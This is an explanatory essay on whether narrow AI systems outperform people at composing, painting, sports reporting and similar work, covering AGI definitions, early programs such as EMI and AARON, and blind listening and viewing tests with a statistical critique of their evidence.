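# Narrow AI that outperforms people at creative and professional tasks, and whether such skills can combine into general intelligence

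## Narrow AI, general AI and what it means to outperform a person

Narrow artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does one task, or a small family of tasks, and that engineers must rebuild or retrain before it can do others. Chess programs and the software that steers driverless cars are examples. A general-purpose model is a single trained model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, that handles many kinds of tasks without being rebuilt for each one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of mental tasks people can. Researchers disagree about what would qualify, and some think it already exists.

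People often claim that narrow, or specialised, AI systems already outperform humans at work once thought to need human talent or training, such as composing songs, making pictures, reporting games, forecasting company earnings and driving. They also claim that engineers could create general intelligence by combining these abilities in one model or in a network of systems that pass work to each other.

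One can accept that narrow AI outperforms people at particular tasks and still deny that such skills combine into general intelligence. Even if every existing job had a program that did it better than any person, the collection might be unable to take up a new job that nobody had written a program for. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) raises this objection to checklist definitions of AGI, arguing that a set of narrow capabilities is not obviously general intelligence and that the list is never complete. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) are much more favourable to specialised systems in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They want researchers to build the strongest ones they can and join them into larger systems where needed, but they would not call the result "general", a word they think does not fit even human beings.

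### Where narrow AI stops

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, considers an AI system narrow, or specific to its domain, if nobody can switch it to another domain without redesigning it. His examples are two IBM machines. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, will not learn to sort mail however many times someone demonstrates it, and Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, cannot drive a car. An average person, by contrast, can work as a cook, a driver or a babysitter. They may need some teaching but learn efficiently, perhaps just by watching.

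A narrow AI can still perform a complex task. A self-driving car has to recognise obstacles, reason about traffic rules and plan a route, and keep doing all three as conditions change. Yet, as O'Reilly's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* points out, nobody would expect the car to hold a conversation or lay out a garden.

The test is hard to apply because it is unclear what counts as a redesign, as with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five in 2016. Its successors needed far fewer human example games and less built-in knowledge of Go, and eventually researchers did not have to supply the rules. But every strategy the programs learned was still specific to one game. In 2021, a Stanford study panel wrote in AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* that the method for producing the Go player was general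 but the player itself was not. If retraining counts as redesign, the whole AlphaGo line is narrow. This stricter reading is probably more useful, since someone with a job to do has only the trained program, not the laboratory that could retrain it.

### Two definitions of AGI that disagree

Yampolskiy's contrast between Deep Blue and the babysitter contains two ideas, that a general system can *do* many things and that it can *learn* new ones. Goldfeder and colleagues sort the published definitions of AGI by this distinction.

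OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of puzzle tests for AI, defines it by the ability to learn. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Greg Kamradt describes AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that could do most paid work when it was released, but never learned anything afterwards, would satisfy OpenAI's definition but not the foundation's. A system that could pick up any trade at human speed would satisfy the foundation's definition before it had learned any, but would not satisfy OpenAI's until it could do most paid work.

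Both definitions were applied to GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached AGI and left users to judge whether Astra met the definition. Part of the case for calling it AGI was Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, in which the player must work out both the goal and how to reach it. Earlier that year, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when its reasoning was preserved between moves. In 96% of the levels it needed fewer actions than the median person who took the test.

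That is strong evidence of fast learning, at least in small abstract games, but it doesn't show how well Astra does most economically valuable work. EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI had reported no result for the model on GDPval, the company's own test of tasks from paid occupations. OpenAI was therefore citing a test of learning, although it defines AGI by work. The foundation that defines AGI by learning said it was not claiming Astra was AGI, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). In the same article, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

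Both kinds of definition have known weaknesses. A definition by doing requires someone to choose the tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that the party claiming success usually chooses it. For a definition by learning, the difficulty is deciding what counts as learning. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* gives the example of a model that handles a new task after reading a few examples in its prompt. The model may have learned the task, or its training may have been so broad that the task was never really new. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement over when AGI will arrive to forecasters' different definitions of it.

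### A line that has blurred

The Stanford panel wrote in 2021 that all state-of-the-art AI applications were narrow, but this is no longer true. Some leading systems are still built for a single job, such as driving or generating songs. But general-purpose models, given a narrow task in a written instruction, now do much of the writing and analysis that people credit to "AI".

A single model can now do a very wide range of tasks. According to Fried, OpenAI says that Astra can lay out a printed circuit board, build a three-dimensional city scene and fill in a draft tax return. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, adds spreadsheets, slides, websites, legal work and software engineering. It also reports a score of 0.84 out of 1 for transcribing the sheet music of string quartets, compared with 0.19 for the company's previous model. By Yampolskiy's test such a model is not narrow, at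 least for work done on a computer, because nobody redesigns it for each task. Whether it is AGI depends on which of the definitions above is used.

When a study finds that an AI forecast earnings better than analysts did, the AI may be a general-purpose model with a set of accounts pasted into its prompt. In that case, the finding is little evidence of what specialised systems can do. And if one model already has many skills because its makers trained it on a lot of varied material, then combining separate specialised systems is only one possible route to generality. In some fields, general-purpose models have already overtaken the specialised ones.

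Several researchers have therefore given up on a simple division between narrow and general AI. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, replaces it with five levels of generality, the highest being a system that can do all human cognitive tasks. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) keeps narrow AI as a category but divides more general systems by skill. The first level is general-purpose AI that performs like an average human, the second performs like an expert on most tasks, and the third is full AGI, which must also work autonomously and learn efficiently.

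### Four meanings of "outperform"

Outperforming people is easy to define in chess, because a game has a winner. For songs and match reports, which have no winner, people use "outperform" to describe at least four different results.

A claim that a machine outperforms people sometimes means only that people cannot tell its work from a person's. That result shows the machine matched people rather than outperformed them, and its value depends on who made the human examples. If the claim is about replacing paid work, the comparison should be with a competent professional. Amateurs' songs or hurried copywriting are much easier to match. The judges matter too, since a casual listener may miss what a trained musician would hear at once.

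A stronger result is that people prefer the machine's work, choosing it more often or rating it higher. The comparison is again with whoever made the rival pieces, usually a professional but rarely the best in the world. If a hundred people prefer a generated picture to a stock illustrator's, that doesn't show how it would compare with a great painter's. A different hundred people might also choose differently.

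Some work has a measurable outcome, such as the error in a forecast or the number of crashes per million miles, and "outperform" then means getting a better score. The result doesn't depend on taste, but the people AI is compared with vary more than in any other kind of work. In headlines, "AI beats humans" can mean that its earnings forecasts were more accurate than those of professional analysts, that driverless cars crashed less often than ordinary motorists, including drunk and tired ones, or that AlphaGo beat one of the best Go players alive.

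Finally, a machine can do the job more cheaply, faster or in greater volume. The comparison is with a working professional on normal pay, and the machine's output only has to be good enough. CIO's *Five things AIs can do better than us* describes a Financial Times journalist competing with a program called Emma to write up unemployment statistics, as an example of how quickly such programs turn structured data into words. That speed helps a publisher even if every reader would prefer the journalist's version. When a program covers sports matches that no newspaper would have paid anyone to attend, there is no human performance to compare it with.

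A system can succeed in one of these senses and fail in the others, so each needs its own evidence. For example, listeners may mistake a generated song for a person's work but still choose the human-made song when asked which they would play again.

### Which human?

Yampolskiy has a thought experiment about which human to compare an AI with. A company announces a human-level AI, and you ask it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise your phone number. It fails at both. The makers explain that most people would fail too, so the system is human-level.

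Researchers usually make the comparison precise by specifying which people the AI is compared with. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale, summarised by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, on which a "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. They rate narrow and general systems separately. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a version of their table that lists three narrow systems: the voice assistant Siri as competent, Deep Blue as virtuoso, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman. At that time, the table listed no general system as competent or above.

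The word "skilled" matters a great deal in that scale. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI*, a later proposal, compares AI with a demographically representative sample of adults instead. The two standards may be close for driving, because a large share of adults drive, but they are far apart for composing. Most adults cannot write a string quartet, so a program that writes a poor one has already outperformed the median adult, though not necessarily the median composer.

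Definitions of AGI also differ in which person they use for comparison. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the term for roughly median human-level intelligence. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues require AI to match a well-educated adult in both breadth and depth of skill. They judged the AI of 2025 to be narrower than such a person overall but far smarter on some specific tasks. Even the best human is not a natural ceiling. Goldfeder and colleagues ask whether Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player in history, is any good at chess, given how easily an ordinary computer beats him.

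### Kinds of evidence

The evidence for the two parts of the claim varies considerably in strength. A single demonstration, such as one song or one match against a champion, shows that a result is possible, but it may reflect a selection effect, in which someone shows or counts only the best of many outputs. In a blind comparison, judges rate or identify works without knowing who or what made them. This removes the label effect, the change in a rating caused only by telling the judge that a person or a machine made the work. A backtest runs a forecasting method on past data with known outcomes. Look-ahead bias can inflate the score if the system had access to information from after the forecast date, as a language model trained on much of the internet may well have. Records of use, such as crash counts or a newsroom's output, come from real work, but the machine and the people may have faced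 different conditions. Tests of whole jobs give a system an entire project of the kind a client would pay for, including the dull parts that a test of one skill leaves out. To test the claim about combination, researchers join models, or have them pass work to each other, and measure whether the whole can do something its parts could not. Beyond these engineering experiments, there are only arguments about what general intelligence requires and forecasts of when it might arrive.

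## Single demonstrations: early programs that composed, painted and reported games

Long before general-purpose models, programmers built narrow systems that composed in the style of Bach, drew figures freehand and reported on baseball games. These programs became famous mostly through single events, such as one concert or one game report, and in every case people did much of the work.

### Recombining a composer's scores

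David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, began Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI) in 1981 because he was stuck on his own music. He wanted a program that could supply the next note, or the next ten measures, of whatever he was writing. But as he explains in *Experiments in Musical Intelligence*, he knew too little about his own style to code it, so he turned to classical composers. He first coded the basic rules of part-writing, which govern how several melodic lines move against each other. The resulting music mostly obeyed the rules but sounded lifeless, and every new style would have needed new rules.

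For his second method, Cope loaded one composer's scores into a database, and the program cut them into fragments. It also searched for short patterns that recurred across works, which Cope called signatures, and reused them because they mark the composer's style. It then joined fragments into a new piece.

Fragments joined at random would be gibberish. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who lectured widely on the program, reduces its rules for joining them to two. Each melodic line must flow as lines do in the source pieces, and each fragment must have roughly the same position in the new piece as it had in the old one. For example, the program might end a new invention with the ending of one by Bach. *Sounds Like Bach* compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, where each piece must fit its neighbours and make sense in the picture.

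Cope wrote the code, picked the scores and judged which recurring patterns mattered. In *Facing the Music* (1999), he mentions that he usually rejected output that stayed too close to its source. EMI could not set words to music, so for an opera in the style of Mahler, Cope translated the German texts several ways and kept whichever version fitted the notes. By then the project had yielded more than 6,000 works, and Cope considered himself their composer.

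Cope later retired EMI and worked with a successor, Emily Howell. According to *David Cope and Emily* (2010), the program draws on 36 composers, from the sixteenth-century Palestrina to Cope. Cope feeds in a phrase as a kind of question and the program responds. Because he takes part throughout, Emily Howell's music is weaker evidence than EMI's of what a program can compose alone.

### The Bach contest

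In October 1997 Hofstadter presided over a contest at the University of Oregon that Johnson (1997), in *Music by the numbers*, likened to Garry Kasparov's chess match against Deep Blue. Steven Larson, who taught music theory there, wrote a two-part invention, a short piece with two melodic lines, in the style of Bach. His wife, the pianist Winifred Kerner, performed it along with an invention by the program EMI and a genuine piece by Bach. The audience decided that EMI's piece was the real Bach and that Larson's was the computer's. Johnson gives no vote count, so the size of the majority is unclear.

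Hofstadter's other audiences did better. When he played short pieces by Bach and EMI at his lectures and asked for a vote, usually about two-thirds picked the genuine Bach. Even trained musicians could be fooled, though. At the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, nearly all the composition and theory faculty took an EMI mazurka for real Chopin. The Oregon and Eastman results are both impressive, but Oregon was not typical, and newspapers were unlikely to report on an audience that recognised Bach.

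The short form probably helped EMI as well. Hofstadter told Johnson that three seconds of its music sounded like Bach, but that after twenty or thirty seconds it stopped making sense, like random lines from a Keats sonnet. The audience had to say who wrote each piece, not which was best, so EMI beat Larson only at passing for Bach, with one piece each. Cope conceded that real Bach was better, though he asked how many people could come as close.

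### AARON's rules for drawing

Harold Cohen, a painter at the University of California, San Diego, wrote the rules for his program AARON by hand. In *What is an Image?*, he treats art-making itself as rule-based. The early versions of AARON, from the 1970s, could do little more than distinguish a figure from its background and a closed shape from an open one. But AARON based each line on what it had already drawn, which gave the drawings a freehand look. According to the Whitney Museum's *Harold Cohen*, the program combined fixed rules, such as working from foreground to background, with random events that generated the individual lines and shapes.

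In 1980 Cohen studied how small children scribble and then draw a line around the scribble. He had AARON similarly construct a simple inner framework and then trace an outline around it. The shapes immediately looked more like things in the world. By the late 1980s the framework for a human figure was a set of three-dimensional points that Cohen had measured from medical illustrations of the skeleton. AARON used rules about balance to pose the figure, projected the points onto a flat picture and drew the nearest parts first.

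AARON had to work out which parts of a figure were nearest the viewer so that it could draw them first. Cohen (1994), in *The Further Exploits of AARON, Painter*, gives a simplified rule for a figure facing the viewer. The left arm will hide part of the torso if it comes steadily forward from shoulder to elbow to wrist, and the wrist is to the right of the left shoulder in the picture and no higher than the right shoulder. AARON must then draw the arm before the torso.

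Colour took Cohen much longer, because he could not describe in words how he chose colours. At first he coloured AARON's drawings himself and turned some into paintings and murals. He made progress when he realised that he had always told his students to care more about brightness than hue, and by the end of 1992 he thought AARON a "modestly able colorist" on the screen. In 1993 he was still painting canvases by hand from AARON's images, sometimes changing the colours a good deal.

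According to the Computer Arts Society, the artist Larry Cuba called AARON a "Harold Cohen simulator" because he thought Cohen had only modelled his own way of drawing. The description seems fair, but a program that can draw like one established artist is still an achievement. Cohen himself thought AARON proved only that machines could do some things people had assumed required thought, not that they could think or be creative.

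### From box score to match report

StatsMonkey wrote baseball reports from a game's play-by-play record and its box score, a table of runs and player statistics. According to Levin's *Sportswriting Is Monkey Business*, John Templon, a sportswriter with a background in physics, and Nick Allen, a computer scientist turned journalist, built it as graduate students at Northwestern University. A company called Narrative Science grew out of the collaboration. Birnbaum, Hammond and colleagues (2013) patented the method in *System and method for using data and angles to automatically generate a narrative story*.

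| Inning | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owls | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Hawks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | – | 4 |

The play-by-play record also shows that in the eighth inning, with the Hawks down 3–1 and the bases loaded, Reyes hit a double and all three runners scored.

The program first calculates which plays mattered. One measure is win probability, which is each team's chance of winning from a given position, estimated from past games. If Reyes's double raised the Hawks' chance from 25% to 85%, and no other play changed it nearly as much, then the double was the turning point.

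Next the program tests a library of "angles", or types of story, each with its own conditions. A rout might require a margin of six runs, which this game didn't have. A comeback might require the winner to have trailed by at least three, as the Hawks did after the fourth inning. A heroic individual performance might require one player to have driven in more than half of the team's runs, and Reyes drove in three of four.

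Each angle also has an importance value. If a comeback scores 8 and an individual performance 6, the report leads with the comeback and uses Reyes's performance to explain it. The facts that satisfied the conditions then fill a prepared sentence, such as "WINNER came back from DEFICIT runs down to beat LOSER by SCORE when PLAYER doubled with the bases loaded in the INNING." The result is "The Hawks came back from three runs down to beat the Owls by 4–3 when Reyes doubled with the bases loaded in the eighth."

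The patented system keeps its angles separate from the wording, so it can report the same game as a heartbreaking defeat for Owls supporters. A rival company, StatSheet, used a simpler method, with template sentences and a database of about 5,000 phrases, according to Marketplace (2010).

People supplied nearly all the judgement in advance. Kristian Hammond, Narrative Science's chief technology officer, told Paskin (2010), in *The Future of Journalism?*, that the company employed writers to work on the language, including one who covered high-school games for the *Chicago Tribune*. They also had to learn that a report should always mention the pitcher, and that calling a game a blowout might be unkind in high-school football, even if the same margin would justify the word in the professional game. For each new sport or kind of story, someone read every report until the faults were gone.

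In 2011, the University of Virginia pitcher Will Roberts threw a perfect game against George Washington University, meaning that no opposing batter reached base. The report on George Washington's athletics site did not mention this until its second-to-last paragraph. The sports site Deadspin assumed that a machine had written the report, but the writer was human. Narrative Science then obtained the statistics, and its software produced a version that opened with the perfect game. Deadspin conceded that the machine's version was better, as KPBS's *Big Swing* (2011) recounts.

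The human text was a poor standard, however. iMediaEthics' *NPR Wrong?* reports the blogger John Zhu's objection that the text was a university press release, not a sports reporter's story. The university's sports information director said his office existed to promote its own athletes, which may be why the release played down an opponent's triumph. Narrative Science's software could also produce partisan stories. Hammond told Paskin that the Big Ten Network, a college sports channel, had asked for something nice about its teams even when they lost.

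### A portrait at auction

In October 2018 Christie's sold a blurry portrait, *Edmond de Belamy*, to an anonymous telephone bidder for $432,500. Dobush (2018) reported in *There's Brewing Drama Behind That AI-Generated Painting Christie's Sold for $432,500* that the estimate had been $7,000 to $10,000. The French collective Obvious made the portrait with a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images, another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. This method doesn't use hand-written drawing rules like those Cohen gave AARON.

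People still did a lot of the work. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* notes that Obvious selected, printed, marketed and sold the picture. Ian Goodfellow had invented the type of network, and three other researchers had developed the version that generated the image. Robbie Barrat, an artist who was then 19, had written code for producing Renaissance-style images with it. Earlier painters had made the training pictures.

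The price is poor evidence of how good the picture is. Bidders were not judging it blind, because Christie's had marketed it as the first portrait by an algorithm to come up for auction. That label, which could apply to only one portrait in the series, may well have raised the price. Christie's itself described the work in *Obvious and the interface between art and artificial intelligence* as apparently unfinished, with indistinct features and an oddly off-centre composition.

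### What the best of a hundred hides

One success is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible. In 1979 Hofstadter wrote that a program would need to struggle through life, and know joy and loneliness, before it could write music like the great composers'. He later played a mazurka composed by the program EMI and found it expressive. Because he had revered Chopin all his life, his reaction is a serious counterexample to his earlier view.

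But we can infer very little from it about the program's usual output, because of the selection effect. Suppose the quality of a program's pieces follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Any one piece has about a 99.3% chance of falling below the point 2.46 standard deviations above the mean. The chance that a hundred independent pieces all fall below it is 0.993 to the power of 100, or about one half. The best of a hundred therefore has about an even chance of exceeding that point, and on average it lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

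Now suppose the program's pieces score an average of 40 out of 100 and a human composer's score an average of 60, each with a standard deviation of 10. Only about one in forty-four of the program's pieces reaches the composer's average. But if the program's owner generates a hundred pieces, there is a 90% chance that at least one reaches it, and the best will score about 65 on average. An audience that hears only that piece and a typical one by the composer will conclude that the program is better. If the composer could also choose the best of a hundred, that piece would score about 85 on average.

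The calculation assumes that whoever chooses the piece can recognise the best one. If their ratings correlate only 0.5 with the audience's, the expected gain halves to about 1.25 standard deviations, and the chosen piece scores about 52. Choosing well is therefore part of the creative work, and the early programs mostly left it to people. *A Big Data Approach to Computational Creativity* (2013) says a primary criticism of many earlier systems is that they could not evaluate and select their output, and discusses AARON in that context.

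Selection need not be a problem if people report it. For *Weird AI Yankovic* (2020), a program that writes parody lyrics, its author reported needing 31 runs to get 15 results worth sharing, and published all 31. That is mild selection, since keeping the better half of a normal distribution raises the average by only about 0.8 standard deviations.

The famous cases involved more selection, or an unknown amount. Cope limited EMI's published legacy to 11,000 chosen pieces, and *Edmond de Belamy* was one of 11 portraits. Selection is less of a concern with the sports programs. Hammond said in American Journalism Review's *Robot Writers and the Digital Age* (2013) that Narrative Science had written about three million game stories in a year for GameChanger, which published them on its website. That is too many for anyone to have hand-picked the best. The volume is better evidence of a usable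 product than the perfect-game contest was, although it doesn't show that the stories were good.

### Musicians or single-purpose curiosities?

Critics disagreed about whether EMI's music deserved to count as music. One credited the success of a concert to its human performers. When Cope released a recording on a mechanically controlled piano, another complained that it lacked human expression. Cope's best argument was that listeners' judgements depended on who or what they thought had composed the music. He told Johnson that people who assumed a piece was human-made were moved by it and speculated about what the composer meant, but would not admit this once they knew about the computer. His account is anecdotal, though later researchers have tested the same idea with controlled comparisons of songs and pictures.

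The critic Jim Aikin made a better argument than those who objected to the performances. He agreed that EMI's Mozart sounded like Mozart, with the right turns of phrase and cadences in the right places, but he thought it was bad Mozart. A program that recombines existing scores can reproduce a style without being able to tell an inspired piece from a dull one. It also needs a composer like Mozart to have written the scores first. Hofstadter took only a little comfort from this, since human composers borrow too.

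On the evidence of the 1990s, the sceptics were right that EMI was not a musician in the way Larson was, who could write an invention, teach a class and explain why a passage failed. Unlike Deep Blue in chess, EMI had not outperformed the best people in its field. Cope hardly claimed otherwise in 1999, when he named himself as the composer. But he later told Garcia (2015), in *Algorithmic Music*, that computers were without question creative, and that creativity was simple while consciousness and intelligence were hard.

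But these programs were a little more flexible than "single-purpose" suggests. Cope could move EMI from Bach to Scott Joplin by changing the scores in its database. Some of Narrative Science's angles, such as beating expectations, apply equally to company profits and ball games, and Narrative Science went on to produce earnings previews for *Forbes*. People still had to work out what counts as news in a set of accounts, though.

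## Blind comparisons of songs, pictures and sports reports

The Oregon audience that mistook EMI's composition for Bach's heard only one piece by each composer. Researchers have since run blind comparisons with hundreds or thousands of judges and, in the better ones, dozens of works. Most of these studies test whether people can tell which work a machine made, and fewer measure which work people like more.

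### Telling songs apart

Suno is a commercial service that turns a written description into a finished recording, often with vocals. *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether listeners could tell Suno's songs from those of human musicians. The Suno songs came from a Reddit forum where users shared their creations between July 2023 and February 2025. The human songs came from a 2019 collection of music by independent artists on the site Jamendo, compiled before services like Suno existed.

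Each listener heard four pairs of songs, each with one machine song and one human song. Two pairs were random combinations from a pool of five machine songs and five human ones. The other two came from ten matched pairs, in which both songs belonged to the same genre and software had rated the recordings as very similar. Listeners could answer that the first song, the second, both or neither were AI-generated, or that they couldn't tell. A fifth pair, used to check whether people were paying attention, consisted of the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and a generated song whose first line said that it was not a human song.

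Of the 653 people who logged on, the researchers kept the 308 who recognised the Beethoven and knew none of the other songs. These listeners gave 1,232 answers. Those who named one song as the machine's were right 53% of the time on random pairs, which is no better than guessing, and 66% of the time on matched pairs, which is clearly better.

Those percentages cover only the 57% of answers that named one song. In the rest, listeners chose "both" or "neither", which was always wrong, or said they couldn't tell. Of all the answers, 34% were correct. About 700 answers named a song, and if half of them concerned random pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the 53% runs from roughly 48% to 58%. Listeners may have had a slight ability that the test was too small to detect.

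People did better when the songs were more alike, probably because the comparison was more informative. Two similar pop songs differ mainly in how they were made, and a listener can compare the voices directly, whereas a metal track and an electronic one differ in almost every way. Listeners whose comments mentioned vocals, sound or technical quality were more often right, which fits this explanation. On matched pairs with lyrics, accuracy rose to 75%.

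The random pool had only ten songs, so the particular songs may also have contributed to the gap. When Figueiredo's team used a statistical model that allowed some pairs to be harder than others, the advantage of matched pairs was only weakly significant (p = 0.10).

The odds of a correct answer were 1.7 to 3.5 times as high for people who had played an instrument for more than ten years as for those with less than a year's practice, depending on the other variables in the model. That would raise a 50% success rate to between 63% and 78%. Listeners who knew about AI music services also did better, while older listeners did worse. Formal musical education made no clear difference when the model left out practice.

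In 2025, an ordinary listener who heard a Suno song beside an unrelated song by an independent musician could barely tell which one was AI-generated. This is evidence that Suno matched independent musicians, but only with songs its users had thought worth posting. It is not evidence about the best songwriters, because nobody asked Suno to imitate them.

### Liking a track and being moved by it

In an experiment cited by Figueiredo and colleagues, Grötschla and colleagues used AI to generate songs from the descriptive tags of Jamendo recordings. Listeners generally preferred the generated versions.

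A smaller experiment suggests that preference may be the wrong measure for music made for a practical purpose. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri, 2026) used music from Myndstream, a company that produces music for relaxation and wellbeing. A human producer at Myndstream and Suno each received the same two 200-word briefs, one for a calm instrumental and one for an upbeat one. The researchers took Suno's tracks from a single round of generation and did not edit them. In September 2024, 152 people heard one minute of each of the four tracks.

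Listeners preferred the AI tracks in 51% of choices and the human ones in 43%. But when asked which track better conveyed the intended emotion, they chose the human one 59% of the time and the AI one 34%. The two measures differed most for the upbeat music among people who had no information about who made it. In that group, 39% preferred Suno's track, but only 12% thought it conveyed the emotion better. Someone choosing music for an exercise class would presumably care more about how well it conveyed the emotion.

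The result comes from four clips, and a different pair of upbeat tracks could reverse it. One of the two researchers also works for Myndstream, the company that supplied the human music.

The generators have changed since these tests. *YuE2* (2026) compares a new song generator with several rivals, including Suno v5 and v6. In its listening tests, experts preferred YuE2's songs to those of Suno v4.5 and split almost evenly between YuE2 and v5, though the developers had picked the best of eight YuE2 songs for each prompt. The experts compared only machine-made songs, so the results don't show how any of these systems would do against musicians. Still, listeners would probably find the newest songs harder to identify as machine-made than those from 2024.

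### The survey in which 97% failed

The music-streaming company Deezer (2025) announced that 97% of people couldn't tell fully AI-generated music from human-made music. The polling firm Ipsos had played three tracks, two generated and one human-made, to 9,000 adults in eight countries and asked whether each was fully AI-generated.

Deezer did not explain in its announcement what counted as failing. If a listener had to be right about all three tracks, someone who tossed a coin for each would pass one time in eight and fail 87.5% of the time. Someone who was right about 70% of tracks would still fail 66% of the time. Under this rule, a high failure rate would be compatible with a fair ability to recognise generated music.

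People who were only guessing would have scored higher than 3%. If the three judgements were independent and equally difficult, a 3% success rate would mean that people were right about each track only 31% of the time. One of the tracks may have misled nearly everybody, or the questionnaire may have offered a "don't know" option that Ipsos counted as a failure. Either way, the result doesn't show how hard it is to recognise generated music in general, especially with only three tracks.

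The 97% figure has nevertheless been widely repeated. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri, for example, cite it as showing that 97% of participants found AI music perceptually indistinguishable from human music. Deezer also has a stake in the matter, since it promotes its own software for detecting and tagging AI-generated tracks.

### Nine experts against nine

A small test can mislead in a different way. Joonwon Seo trained a model on Beethoven's piano sonatas, then asked 53 people to listen to two excerpts, one by Beethoven and one by the model, and say which a human had composed. Of the 20 experts, who had at least eleven years of formal musical education, nine chose the Beethoven, nine chose the model's excerpt and two were unsure. *Mathematical Foundations of Polyphonic Music Generation via Structural Inductive Bias* (Seo, 2026) presents this even split as strong evidence that the model's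 music is indistinguishable from Beethoven's even to expert listeners.

Eighteen votes cannot support that conclusion. Let *p* be the share of all such experts who would identify the Beethoven correctly. We want the values of *p* that are reasonably compatible with nine correct answers out of 18.

- At *p* = 26%, nine or more correct answers would occur only 2.5% of the time, so this is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.
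- At *p* = 74%, nine or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time, so this is the upper end.

The true figure could therefore be anywhere from about a quarter to about three quarters, so the data don't establish whether experts usually recognise Beethoven or are usually fooled by the machine.

The test was also unlikely to detect a moderate ability. Rejecting guessing at the usual 5% level required at least 14 correct answers from the 18 experts. If experts could identify the Beethoven 65% of the time, a group of 18 would get 14 or more right only about one time in five, and nine or fewer right about one time in seven. Seo would have needed around 385 experts to estimate *p* to within five percentage points.

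Even 385 experts would not be enough if they all heard the same two excerpts, because the result would apply only to that pair. In another part of the study, listeners compared two versions of the model on several prompts. On one prompt, the music from the version Seo favoured lost its pulse, and listeners rated it well below the simpler version's. An imitation test with an excerpt like that might have gone very differently. Among all 53 listeners, 30 picked the machine's excerpt as the human one and 21 picked Beethoven's, a difference that chance could also easily explain.

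### Fifty pictures

In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander showed his readers 50 pictures, 24 by people and 26 by AI, and asked them to say which were which. More than 11,000 people took part. He reported in Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* that the median score was 60%, while random guessing would give 50%.

Alexander made the test difficult on purpose. He chose human works by admired artists, including Gauguin, Basquiat and Klee, along with contemporary digital illustrations. People who make AI art sent him many of the generated pictures, and he discarded those with garbled text or misshapen hands. He mostly avoided the recognisable style of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. He also avoided human pictures with features that were hard for AI to produce, such as text or tangled bodies. Because he selected the pictures this way, a 60% score on this set is weak evidence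 of how often people would recognise an ordinary generated image. But the human works also set an unusually high standard, far above that of the independent musicians in the song experiment.

People scored low partly because they judged by style, although Alexander had warned them not to. He estimated that if half the pictures in a set were human-made, his readers would call 75% of the set human if the style was nineteenth-century, but 31% if it was digital art. Only one of the Impressionist pictures was human-made, a Gauguin, and it was the only one they judged not to be.

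Some people did much better than the median. Professional artists scored 66%, and those who hated AI art scored 68%. Five people got 49 out of 50. If all 11,000 people had guessed, the chance of even one doing so well would be about one in two billion, so these five either had a remarkable eye or had seen some of the pictures or answers before. One of Alexander's friends, a digital artist, explained how she recognised a generated picture of a ruined gateway. She said the details in a real picture have a logic, but the gateway's ornaments didn't resemble anything, even something worn down, and an arch on one side trailed off halfway.

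Alexander also asked people for their favourite pictures. AI made the two chosen most often and six of the top ten. This widely noticed result overstates how much people preferred AI pictures. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed all the responses and found that AI had made 55.6% of people's favourites, compared with 52.2% of the other pictures they judged. Many of the most popular AI pictures were also Impressionist, and when Alexander left out that style, human works took the top two places.

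Alexander's readers seem to have liked carefully chosen AI pictures about as much as carefully chosen human ones. These readers are not typical of the public, and probably know more about AI than most people.

A smaller controlled study had similar results but is weak evidence. In *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, Gajewska (2025) showed pictures by DALL-E 2 and human paintings matched for style and content to 46 Polish students of cognitive or computer science. Under some conditions the students did no better than chance at telling them apart, and they rated the generated pictures as highly as the human ones. But the ratings covered only four pictures, and OpenAI had already chosen most of the generated images to post on social media. One pair was Gustav Klimt's *The Kiss* and DALL-E 2's variation on it, so anyone who knew the painting could answer correctly without judging the pictures.

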